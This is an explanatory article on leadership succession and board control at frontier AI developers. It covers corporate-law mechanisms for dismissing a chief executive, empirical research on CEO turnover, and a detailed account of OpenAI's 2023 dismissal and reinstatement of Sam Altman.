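# Leadership succession crises at frontier AI developers and what they reveal about control

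## Who can appoint and remove the head of an AI company?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. At the end of 2026 the best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February. The head of such a company has a large say in what it trains, when it releases a system and how much it spends on safety, so it matters who can give that person the job and who can take it away. Company law supplies part of the answer. The rest depends on whom the staff, the investors and the suppliers will follow. (Control of a company is a separate matter from technical control of an AI system, which concerns whether the system does what people intend.)

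### The ordinary chain of removal

A company's shareholders elect the directors, who form its board, and vote on a few other matters, chiefly mergers and changes to the company's founding documents. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts. In practice the board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. If the post falls vacant, the bylaws determine who fills it, or the board does if the bylaws contain no rule.

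Shareholders normally cannot remove a chief executive without going through the board. In 2015 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, because it would have kept directors from performing one of their most important functions, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone*. To give shareholders this power, a company has to write it into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that ranks above the bylaws.

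Shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove and replace one director or the whole board, usually without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, whose directors are divided into two or three groups with overlapping terms. Shareholders need cause to remove one of these directors early, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If the board has three groups, a hostile majority would have to win two annual elections in a row to replace most of the directors.

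Directors, however, cannot remove one another. The Court of Chancery reaffirmed this in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), a case summarised on the legal site Mondaq, when it struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. A chief executive who is also a director can therefore be dismissed by the board and still keep their board seat until shareholders act.

Boards are small, so attendance can affect the outcome of a vote. Unless a company has stricter rules, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can decide the vote. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents.

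To find out who controls a company on paper, one asks who can dismiss the chief executive, then who can dismiss those people, and so on until reaching someone nobody can dismiss. In an ordinary listed company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the board can be dismissed only by the shareholders, who are the last step. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) use the same test in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, where they define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace someone. Directors may also owe investors legal duties, but at the companies Fried and Reiter study, those duties do not stop directors from putting other aims ahead of profit.

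### Legal forms that change the chain

A Delaware company may give one class of its stock the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Most of the unusual arrangements at AI developers are variations on this device, in which the company creates a special share with the right to elect directors and gives that share to a chosen holder.

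Supervoting stock carries far more votes than its share of the company's value, so it shifts final control over the board from the shareholders at large to whoever holds it, generally a founder. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and has 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He is also Meta's chief executive, so he can replace the directors who have the power to dismiss him. Some companies limit the arrangement with a sunset clause, which ends the special votes after a set date or event. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association of large shareholders, wants such votes to lapse within seven years of a company's stock market listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. In a letter about SpaceX, CII (2026) objected that the company's supervoting shares had no time limit.

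SpaceX has gone a step further than Meta. Its Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of all votes after the listing at about 82.4%. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, quotes wording under which Musk can lose his executive posts only "by the vote of Class B holders". That removes a link. At Meta the directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg and then face the consequences, whereas SpaceX's directors do not have the power to begin with. (SpaceX is a Texas company, so the Delaware rules above do not bind it.)

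A trust that elects directors gives people with no financial stake in the company power over its board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one example. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are financially disinterested and hold a class of stock with no economic value that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

Under nonprofit control, a charity holds the decisive share in the company, and the charity's board decides how to use it. That board has no shareholders above it, and in some charities the directors choose their own successors. The outside check is a state attorney general, who supervises charities. OpenAI works this way. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as the nonprofit keeps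 its special stock.

Of these arrangements, the public benefit corporation gets the most attention but changes the chain of appointment least. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The form gives directors more grounds on which to act, which could matter a good deal to a board that wanted to dismiss a commercially successful chief executive over safety. But it does not affect who elects or removes those directors, and it does not give the public a way to enforce the purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that if an ordinary public benefit corporation ignored its mission, only shareholders would have recourse.

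It is disputed whether the chain of appointment should end with people investors cannot replace. Fried and Reiter call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and count only three companies that have given them power over investors in this way: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and its staff hold equity. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, and that those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI endangered investors and set back their own mission. Two bad episodes among three companies are thin evidence for a general rule, and by Fried and Reiter's own account Ben & Jerry's kept its conflicts private for about two decades. Even so, if guardians cannot be replaced, the company has no internal way to correct their mistakes.

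### Formal and real authority

Everything so far concerns the right to decide, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls formal authority. The paper distinguishes this from real authority, the effective control over decisions. It observes that shareholders often have little control over a board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

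Their model explains how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A principal (say, a board) and an agent (a chief executive) have to choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. Each can spend effort to find out. The board succeeds with probability $E$ and the chief executive with probability $e$. The board's favourite project is worth $B$ to the board, and the chief executive's favourite is worth $b$ to the chief executive. If the chief executive's favourite goes ahead, the board gets only $\alpha B$ on average, and in the opposite case the chief executive gets $\beta b$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. When the board holds formal authority, the expected payoffs are

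$$U_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$U_A = E\,\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

where $g_P$ and $g_A$ are the costs of finding out. With probability $E$ the board knows enough to pick its own project. With probability $(1-E)e$ only the chief executive knows, and the board approves the proposal, since choosing blind could turn out worse. If neither knows, nothing happens. Suppose a part-time board understands one decision in five and a full-time chief executive understands nine in ten. The chief executive then gets their way 72% of the time and the board 20%, although the board has the final word in every case.

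A board could close the gap by learning more, but this would weaken the chief executive's incentive to look for good projects. The chief executive's gain from extra effort is proportional to $(1-E)b$, which falls as the board overrules more often. Aghion and Tirole also write that real authority shifts downward when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must all agree. At least the first two conditions seem to apply to boards of AI developers. Not For Private Gain makes a similar complaint about the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, arguing that part-time directors without staff cannot effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees in a fast-moving field.

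The model does not cover every way a dismissal can fail. In it, an informed principal can always overrule the agent, and the decision holds. But directors who know exactly what they want may be unable to enforce a dismissal because everyone else threatens to leave. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic version, in which no decision makes either side worse off than having no project, but they note that it becomes relevant again once the principal's choice can badly hurt the agent. They also cite an older definition by Herbert Simon, in which a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". When a board dismisses a chief executive, many people have to accept the decision before it takes effect in practice.

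Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that ownership is only one source of power inside a company. Another, sometimes better, source is access to critical resources, the things production cannot do without. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), also by Rajan and Zingales, illustrates the idea with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to impose discipline by cutting the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors had acted within their legal rights, but Saatchi's talent gave him control over the talent of his colleagues and clients, who had grown used to working with him and were worth less without him.

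At an AI developer the critical resources are of several kinds, and they do not all behave like Saatchi's clients.

- Researchers can resign, and no company can own them. Much of their value lies in knowing how to work with particular colleagues on particular systems, so they have reason to move as a group or not at all. A leader whom they would follow has power that no certificate of incorporation confers.
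- Computing contracts secure the data-centre capacity on which a developer trains and runs its systems. The company signs them, so they stay behind when a chief executive goes. They also have to be paid for. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion against $131 billion on hand, about six to one.
- Capital has to keep arriving to cover such commitments. Investors who trust the dismissed leader more than the board can hold back the next round, or finance a rival.
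- Model weights are the numbers that a system acquires in training; anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. They are the company's property, and a departing leader cannot lawfully take them.

The comparison with an advertising agency therefore holds only in part. After a walkout, an AI developer's board would still have the weights and the contracts, whereas Saatchi's board had lost a sizeable portion of the firm. The value of keeping them depends on how fast the field moves. Rajan and Zingales argue that rapid innovation protects a company with a large, loyal core of specialists, because whatever the leavers know is out of date by the time they have rebuilt. But if the core itself leaves, rapid innovation hurts the company, because the weights it keeps will soon be out of date too.

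Real authority over who leads an AI developer is the practical ability to make a decision hold, and it depends on staff, money and computing power as well as information. Rajan and Zingales conclude from the Saatchi case that the directors should have gathered power much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients, instead of only overseeing appointments and pay.

### Types of succession crisis

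A succession crisis is an actual or attempted change of leader in which people openly dispute who leads or who has the right to decide, or in which no successor is ready. A retirement with a prepared successor does not count, even if it upsets investors.

In a contested dismissal, the board uses its formal authority and people with real authority resist. The standard case is OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fried and Reiter, Altman got his job back and all but one of the original directors left. This was a board overhaul, meaning the replacement of most of the people who hold the power to dismiss. An overhaul draws less attention than a dismissal but may matter for longer, because the new directors will decide any future dismissal.

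A founder's departure leaves the legal chain intact. The founder chooses to leave, perhaps to start a competitor, and the harm comes from losing the people and ideas that go too. This is common outside AI. Rajan and Zingales cite Amar Bhide's finding that 71% of the companies on the Inc 500, a list of young and fast-growing firms, had founders who were exploiting an opportunity that their previous employer had created.

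When the head of a company suddenly falls ill or dies, there is no dispute about who may appoint a successor, but there may be no candidate ready. In the nearest recent example, the executive was not the company's head. Fidji Simo, who led product and business at OpenAI, stepped down in July 2026 to recover from a chronic illness, as dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery From* (2026). The problem would be harder at a company whose chief executive also holds the controlling votes, because one illness could leave nobody able to run the company or use those votes.

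The table shows who could formally appoint and remove the head of each company as of December 2026. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no public shareholders of its own, so its head answers to more senior executives before any board gets involved.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its head | Who can remove those people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The company's board | The nonprofit's board; also two-thirds of shareholders, within limits that Not For Private Gain describes |
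| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for the majority it elects; for the rest, mainly the co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most votes |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes |
| SpaceX/xAI | Class B shareholders, in effect Elon Musk | Nobody, while Musk holds most Class B votes |

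## How do companies usually replace a chief executive?

About a tenth of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American listed companies, change their chief executive each year, according to Celentano and Mello (2024). In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) examined 4,141 departures at such companies and attributed 2,193, a little over half, to retirement. Boards dismissed 870 chief executives over job performance and 153 over personal conduct, together about a quarter of the total. Death and illness accounted for 117 departures, and another 117 people left for a new venture or a different employer. Most of the remaining cases involved interim chiefs or mergers.

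Forced turnover, in which the board makes the chief executive leave, is the most useful kind for judging whether a board's formal authority works. It is also the hardest to count, because companies do not have to disclose why a chief executive left and both sides usually benefit if a dismissal passes for a retirement. Researchers' estimates of the yearly rate range from about 1% to over 6%, depending on their method and what they count.

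### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

When Starbucks replaced Laxman Narasimhan in August 2024, the company announced that he was "stepping down" with immediate effect. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* cites this as a typical example of an exit with a high "Push-out Score", which rates how likely it is that the board forced the executive out.

Academic studies mostly rely on a procedure that the finance scholar Robert Parrino published in 1997. Its steps, as exechange summarises them, are roughly these:

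1. If the press reports that the board fired the chief executive or forced them out, the departure counts as forced.
2. Among the rest, nearly everyone aged 60 or over counts as having left voluntarily.
3. A younger person's departure counts as forced if the press gives no innocent reason for it, such as ill health or a new job. It also counts as forced if the company calls it a retirement but announced it less than six months ahead.
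4. The researcher then searches the business press, and moves a case back to voluntary if the person took a comparable post elsewhere or left for reasons that had nothing to do with the company.

The age rule presumably counts some chief executives as leaving voluntarily when they were dismissed, or resigned because they expected to be. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, applied Parrino's steps to American listed companies and found that 13.7% of chief executives left "voluntarily" each year at companies in the bottom 5% for stock returns, compared with 6.8% at companies in the top 5%.

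Jenter and Lewellen therefore stopped sorting individual cases and asked how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Suppose that a chief executive can leave for reasons unrelated to performance, with yearly probability $P_{other}$, or because of bad performance, with a probability $P_{perf}(x)$ that depends on the company's recent stock return $x$. Some people would have left for both reasons in the same year, so the total is

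$$P_{turn}(x) = P_{other} + P_{perf}(x) - P_{other}\,P_{perf}(x)$$

and therefore

$$P_{perf}(x) = \frac{P_{turn}(x) - P_{other}}{1 - P_{other}}$$

The estimate of $P_{other}$, the chance that a chief executive leaves in a given year for reasons other than bad results, is the turnover rate at the best-performing companies. About 7.7% of chief executives left each year in the top tenth of companies by performance, and about 18.7% in the bottom tenth. An estimated $(0.187 - 0.077)/(1 - 0.077)$, or about 12%, of chief executives in the bottom tenth therefore left each year because of bad results.

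Across 2,977 companies from 1993 to 2011, departures over performance averaged 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. This method assumes that no chief executive in the top tenth by performance leaves over performance, which is probably slightly wrong. A second method without this assumption gave 6.4% a year and 55% of departures. Parrino's steps, applied to nearly the same sample, gave a forced rate of only 2.8% a year.

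These figures measure slightly different things. Performance-induced turnover includes a chief executive who quits voluntarily after three bad years, and it excludes a successful one whom the board fires over a scandal. Forced turnover is the right concept for judging whether boards can remove people, as Jenter and Lewellen themselves say, although the 2.8% estimate of it is probably too low.

Gentry and colleagues instead had people read the news coverage and company filings for every case. They treated a departure as voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it. When they compared their list with three others from published studies, any two lists disagreed on 10% to 25% of departures about whether they were dismissals.

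One disputed case was Ray Irani, who gave up the top job at Occidental Petroleum at 75 and stayed on as executive chairman. By the usual criteria this was an ordinary retirement. But large investors had been demanding change, and Gentry and colleagues read it as a negotiated ouster, in which Irani's large shareholding and two decades in charge let him bargain over the terms. (The database is public, and the version described in *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021) covers a longer period than the original article.)

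The Conference Board, an American business research group, uses a cruder rule. It counts a departure as a dismissal if the chief executive was under 64 and the company's industry-adjusted stock return was in the bottom quarter of the S&P 500, according to *CEO Succession Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Under this rule, firing a chief executive would count as a voluntary succession if the company's stock had done well.

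Chief executive departures may not divide cleanly into forced and voluntary. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that Push-out Scores for departures between 2017 and 2021 are spread fairly evenly along the scale, with slightly more at the high end. Many exits seem to be partly the board's doing and partly the executive's.

### Why boards dismiss so rarely

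A low dismissal rate could mean that boards choose well, or that directors keep chief executives whom shareholders would rather see gone. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to separate these explanations by modelling the board's decision. He found that boards behave as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

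Nobody can observe that cost directly, so Taylor infers it from how seldom boards act. In models of this family, the board does not know how able its chief executive is and learns from results. Say that it starts with an estimate $m_0$ whose uncertainty (variance) is $\sigma_0^2$, and that each year's performance $y_i$ equals true ability plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ years its best estimate is

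$$m_t = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\sigma^2}$$

The board compares the value of the company under this person, $V(m_t)$, with its expected value under an unknown successor, $V_{new}$. In simplified form, it dismisses when

$$V_{new} - V(m_t) > k + e$$

Here $k$ is the real cost to the company, such as severance pay, search fees and disruption. The term $e$, which Taylor calls entrenchment, is the burden that directors feel and shareholders do not, such as losing a friend or going through an unpleasant few months. In his full model, the board can also use information other than profits, such as changes in market share or how the chief executive spends their time.

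Most of the quantities can be estimated from data on profits and departures. The value of $e$ is then chosen so that the model predicts as many dismissals as actually occur. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, about 2% of chief executives at the largest American companies are dismissed each year. With $e$ set to zero, the model predicts 13%. The prediction falls to 2% only if boards act as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is a real cost to the company and the other $1 billion is entrenchment. (These figures differ from the $200 million in Taylor's summary, which is a lower bound for the average board.) Removing the entrenchment would raise shareholder value by about 3%.

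The billion-dollar estimate calls for caution for several reasons. Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, and less after 1990 than before. Bloxham (2011) reports in *Should more CEOs be fired?* that the 2% dismissal rate comes from press reports and that Taylor thinks it probably understates the true rate. If boards dismiss more chief executives than that, a smaller cost would explain their behaviour in the model.

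*How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) does not sort departures in advance. It also models pay, which gives investors another way to discipline a chief executive. It estimates a replacement cost of 3.4% of a company's assets, about half of Taylor's 6%, and an even lower dismissal rate of 1.2% a year.

The learning assumption is also doubtful. In the formula above, every past year carries the same weight, and each new year matters less than the last. If one year's results are as noisy as the board's first impression, the first year moves the estimate halfway towards the new result, and the tenth moves it one eleventh of the way. Jenter and Lewellen tested both predictions and rejected them. Boards gave results from three years back about a third of the weight of last year's, and mostly ignored anything older. Their sensitivity to new results barely declined over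 a chief executive's first ten years. One explanation is that the fit between a person and a company keeps changing, which makes old results less informative. If so, in an industry that changes as fast as AI, a founder's early record may be of little use to a board deciding whether to keep them.

Entrenchment is also a residual, so it includes every reason for directors' hesitation that does not show up in the accounts. Suppose a board keeps its chief executive because it expects half the senior staff to follow them out. The walkout never happens, so it is missing from the measured costs of dismissals, and the model would attribute the board's caution to friendship or indifference. The finding that boards treat a dismissal as very expensive looks solid, but it is much less certain how much of that expense is real, particularly at a company whose main asset is its people.

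### Heirs, contests and outside hires

A board can promote a new chief executive from inside the company or hire one from outside. In *Passing the Baton* (1987), the business scholar Richard Vancil distinguished two ways of choosing an insider. In a relay succession, the company names an heir, typically as president or chief operating officer, who works alongside the chief executive for some time and then takes over. In a contest, often called a horse race, several senior insiders compete for the post.

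A relay lets the board observe one heir for a long time while the heir gradually takes over contacts and duties, but the board may stop considering anyone else. A contest lets the board compare candidates, but the losers know the business well and have a reason to leave. An outsider brings skills that the company lacks, but the board knows less about how well that person will do the job.

Insiders seem to do better than outside hires. FM magazine's *The cost of a forced CEO succession* reports figures from the consultancy Strategy& in which boards later forced out 36% of outside hires and 25% of insiders. Much of the difference may arise because companies in trouble are more likely to look outside, and anyone who takes over such a company is more likely to fail.

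CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (2024) reports that dismissals were more closely tied to performance at companies whose chief executive was an insider appointed under a succession plan than at companies with a planned outside hire or no plan. The researchers attribute this to planning giving directors better information about internal candidates, so they notice sooner when the choice was wrong.

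Most companies appear to replace their chief executive without much of a plan. In *CEO Succession Roulette*, Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022) hand-collected disclosures for more than 3,000 American public companies that changed leader between 1994 and 2010, and found that only 12.9% of the changes followed a succession plan. A typical plan sets out general procedures for choosing a leader and is not written for a particular chief executive. The drug company Pfizer, for instance, had been publishing its procedures since 1998 and used them to replace Hank McKinnell in 2006.

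Companies with succession plans were 6.6% less likely to force out their chief executive and about 7.1% less likely to appoint an interim one. They also lost fewer other senior executives after the change, and their share prices fluctuated less during the successor's first year. Their new chief executives tended to stay longer. However, these companies were no more likely to promote an insider.

Cvijanović and colleagues also found that boards with succession plans respond more strongly to poor performance. This is compatible with fewer forced exits if planning prevents some bad appointments and makes the others easier to undo. Removing a chief executive is less risky when the board already knows who could take over.

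It is harder to tell how much of this the plans cause. Cvijanović and colleagues matched companies on observable traits, but entrenched chief executives tend to resist formal planning, and their boards may be weak in ways that no data set records. The study's definition of a planned change also makes plans look more orderly than they are. A change counted as planned only if the company had disclosed its plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change, so a company that dropped its plan in a panic would count as having none.

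Estimates of what poor planning costs have a similar weakness. Strategy& estimated that forced successions cost each company about $1.8 billion a year more than planned ones would have, according to FM magazine. In the unplanned cases, median shareholder returns fell by 13% in the year before the change and by 0.6% in the year after. Most of the damage therefore came before the chief executive left, and was probably more a cause of the dismissal than a result of it. *Does CEO Succession Planning Disclosure Create Shareholder Value?*, which measures how share prices move when companies announce their planning practices, describes the earlier evidence on the benefits as mixed. Cvijanović and colleagues did find positive returns around a company's first disclosure of a plan.

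### Why success costs founders their jobs

Founders should be harder to remove than hired managers because they often own a large part of the company, chose many of the staff, and are attached to what they built. At listed companies, this protection seems partial. Jenter and Lewellen found that founders were less likely than other chief executives to be openly forced out, but no less likely to leave after bad performance. Boards may simply remove founders less openly.

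Start-ups follow a different pattern, in which a founder's success can hasten their replacement. For *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Noam Wasserman did field research and then studied the succession histories of 202 Internet companies. He used event-history analysis, which tracks companies over time, to estimate how the chance of replacement changed after particular events. The chance rose sharply after a company finished its product and after it raised a round of money from outside investors. Wasserman calls this a paradox of success, because everyone wanted the founder to achieve both.

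Until the product is finished, a company mainly needs a chief executive who can get it built. Afterwards it needs one who can sell it, hire quickly and run a larger organisation. A founder who is excellent at building the product may have no experience of this later work. Each funding round also reduces the founder's power to keep the job, because investors usually receive votes and board seats in return for their capital. Wasserman (2017) treats this as a trade-off in which founders give up control to get the resources they need to grow.

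Other research supports the link between investors and founder replacement. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* notes that founders of venture-backed companies appear to lose the post at markedly higher rates than founders without powerful outside investors. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018), in *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering*, examined nearly all American stock market listings between 1992 and 2002. Companies that had raised more funding rounds were less likely to have founders in executive posts when they listed. Fast sales growth did not have this effect. Raising money seems to put founders' jobs at risk more reliably than strong performance does.

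Eckhardt and colleagues also found, however, that founders were more likely to remain chief executive where the top management team held a lot of specialised technical knowledge. A professional manager from outside may be unable to judge what the technology can do, or to learn it quickly. This evidence suggests that AI developers' dependence on scarce expertise helps founders stay, while their constant fundraising makes replacement more likely. The funding effect should be weaker where founders sell shares without selling votes, as holders of supervoting stock can.

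In Wasserman's sample, nearly all the successors came from outside, and many of the founders stayed at the company after losing the top job, which can make the handover awkward. STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, notes that the loyal employees the founder brought together may lose morale or quit if the founder is angry. The Saatchi investors had the same problem at a long-established company.

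### One dismissal among ten companies

The main estimates of how often boards remove chief executives are as follows.

| Research | Companies and period | What counts | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remesal | American public companies, chief executives appointed 1993–2013 | Dismissals for poor results, as inferred by a model | 1.2% |
| Taylor | Largest American companies, 1970–2006 | Dismissals identified from press reports | About 2% |
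| Jenter and Lewellen | American listed companies, 1993–2010 | Forced departures under Parrino's steps | 2.8% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | American listed companies, 1993–2011 | All departures caused by poor performance | 4.4% to 6.4% |

The rate of forced departures also varies from year to year. Among companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American index, exechange counted 48 in 2017 (roughly 1.6%) and 134 in 2024 (roughly 4.5%).

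Now take ten AI developers over five years and apply the 2.8% rate. Ten companies for five years make 50 company-years, and $50 \times 0.028 = 1.4$, so one or two dismissals would be normal. If the companies are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^{50} \approx 0.76$$

At Remesal's rate of 1.2% a year, the expected number of dismissals is 0.6 and the chance of at least one is 45%. The true rate for AI developers may well be lower than the average, because the average includes failing companies and because founders lead several of the developers. But even at 1% a year, the chance would be about 40%. It is therefore unremarkable that one AI developer's board dismissed its chief executive, but the reversal of that dismissal needs explaining.

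The research is less helpful on the circumstances of such a dismissal. It mostly covers mature, listed companies, and Jenter and Lewellen required at least three years of performance data for each chief executive. It measures performance by profit or share price. A private company has no daily share price, and a board with a duty to a charitable mission may dismiss someone for reasons that a share price would never reflect. In Taylor's model, such a board would have to replace $V$ with a different kind of value, which there is no obvious way to estimate. The averages also come mostly from companies whose shareholders could replace the directors if they disliked the result.

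There is the least data on leaders who come back. None of the eight codes that Gentry and colleagues use marks a return, and in Taylor's model the board always replaces a dismissed chief executive with someone new. Most of the famous returns took years or followed a retirement. Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a power struggle and came back in 1997, when the company was in serious trouble. Bob Iger retired from Disney at the end of 2021, and the board brought him back in November 2022 to replace his own successor. Both boards had first tried someone else and been disappointed.

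Dismissed chief executives also tend to have little bargaining power. Taylor cites earlier studies in which those who went on to run another company ran one 90% smaller, for much less pay. A board can therefore normally assume that a chief executive it fires will not get a better offer within days.

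## Why was OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman reversed?

Microsoft offered Sam Altman a job three days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, and two days later he was OpenAI's chief executive again. The board had the legal right to dismiss him and no legal obligation to take him back. The directors reinstated him because almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, promised jobs to everyone who did, and the directors had given neither the staff nor Microsoft a good reason to accept their decision.

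### How four directors became a majority

At the start of 2023, nine people sat on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company. Three of them left during the year: the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. The remaining six included Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four.

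OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or advance warning. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company do not have this power, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could remove a director.

Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

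When Sutskever took his concerns to the outside directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, using material that came mostly or entirely from Murati. At the start, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

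### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November 2023 Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Altman asked whether he could do anything to help. (The exchange appears in Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, summarises.)

In that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive, said that a search for a permanent one was under way, and predicted a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)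 listed three others who left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Microsoft's executives learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did. *Interim OpenAI CEO*, by Woo, Gardizy and colleagues, reported at the time that Murati told a staff meeting the relationship with Microsoft was stable. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the board should have contacted its largest investor first and that the affair looked to him like "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

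On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return, reportedly including Microsoft, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital, which was leading a planned sale of employees' shares. Altman went home to San Francisco and, the New Yorker reported much later, planned his return with lawyers, former staff, a communications consultant and the head of Airbnb. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The board reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman come back, but then let the deadline pass.

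That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner agrees that the call took place, but Marketing AI Institute quotes her as writing that she did not arrange it and that Sutskever is wrong about the others' support. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not specify.

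By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, who were negotiating at OpenAI's headquarters with Nadella as mediator. The directors sought another chief executive, but Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down. That evening the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, making him OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days. In text messages to Altman that AIChief quotes, Murati called Shear "rando twitch guy" and hoped that Nadella could help undo the appointment. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

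Microsoft then said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed. Hao writes that Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides had settled by Wednesday 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, who became chairman. Altman got less than he wanted, as neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat and he accepted an internal investigation of his conduct. According to California Insider, his conditions had included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

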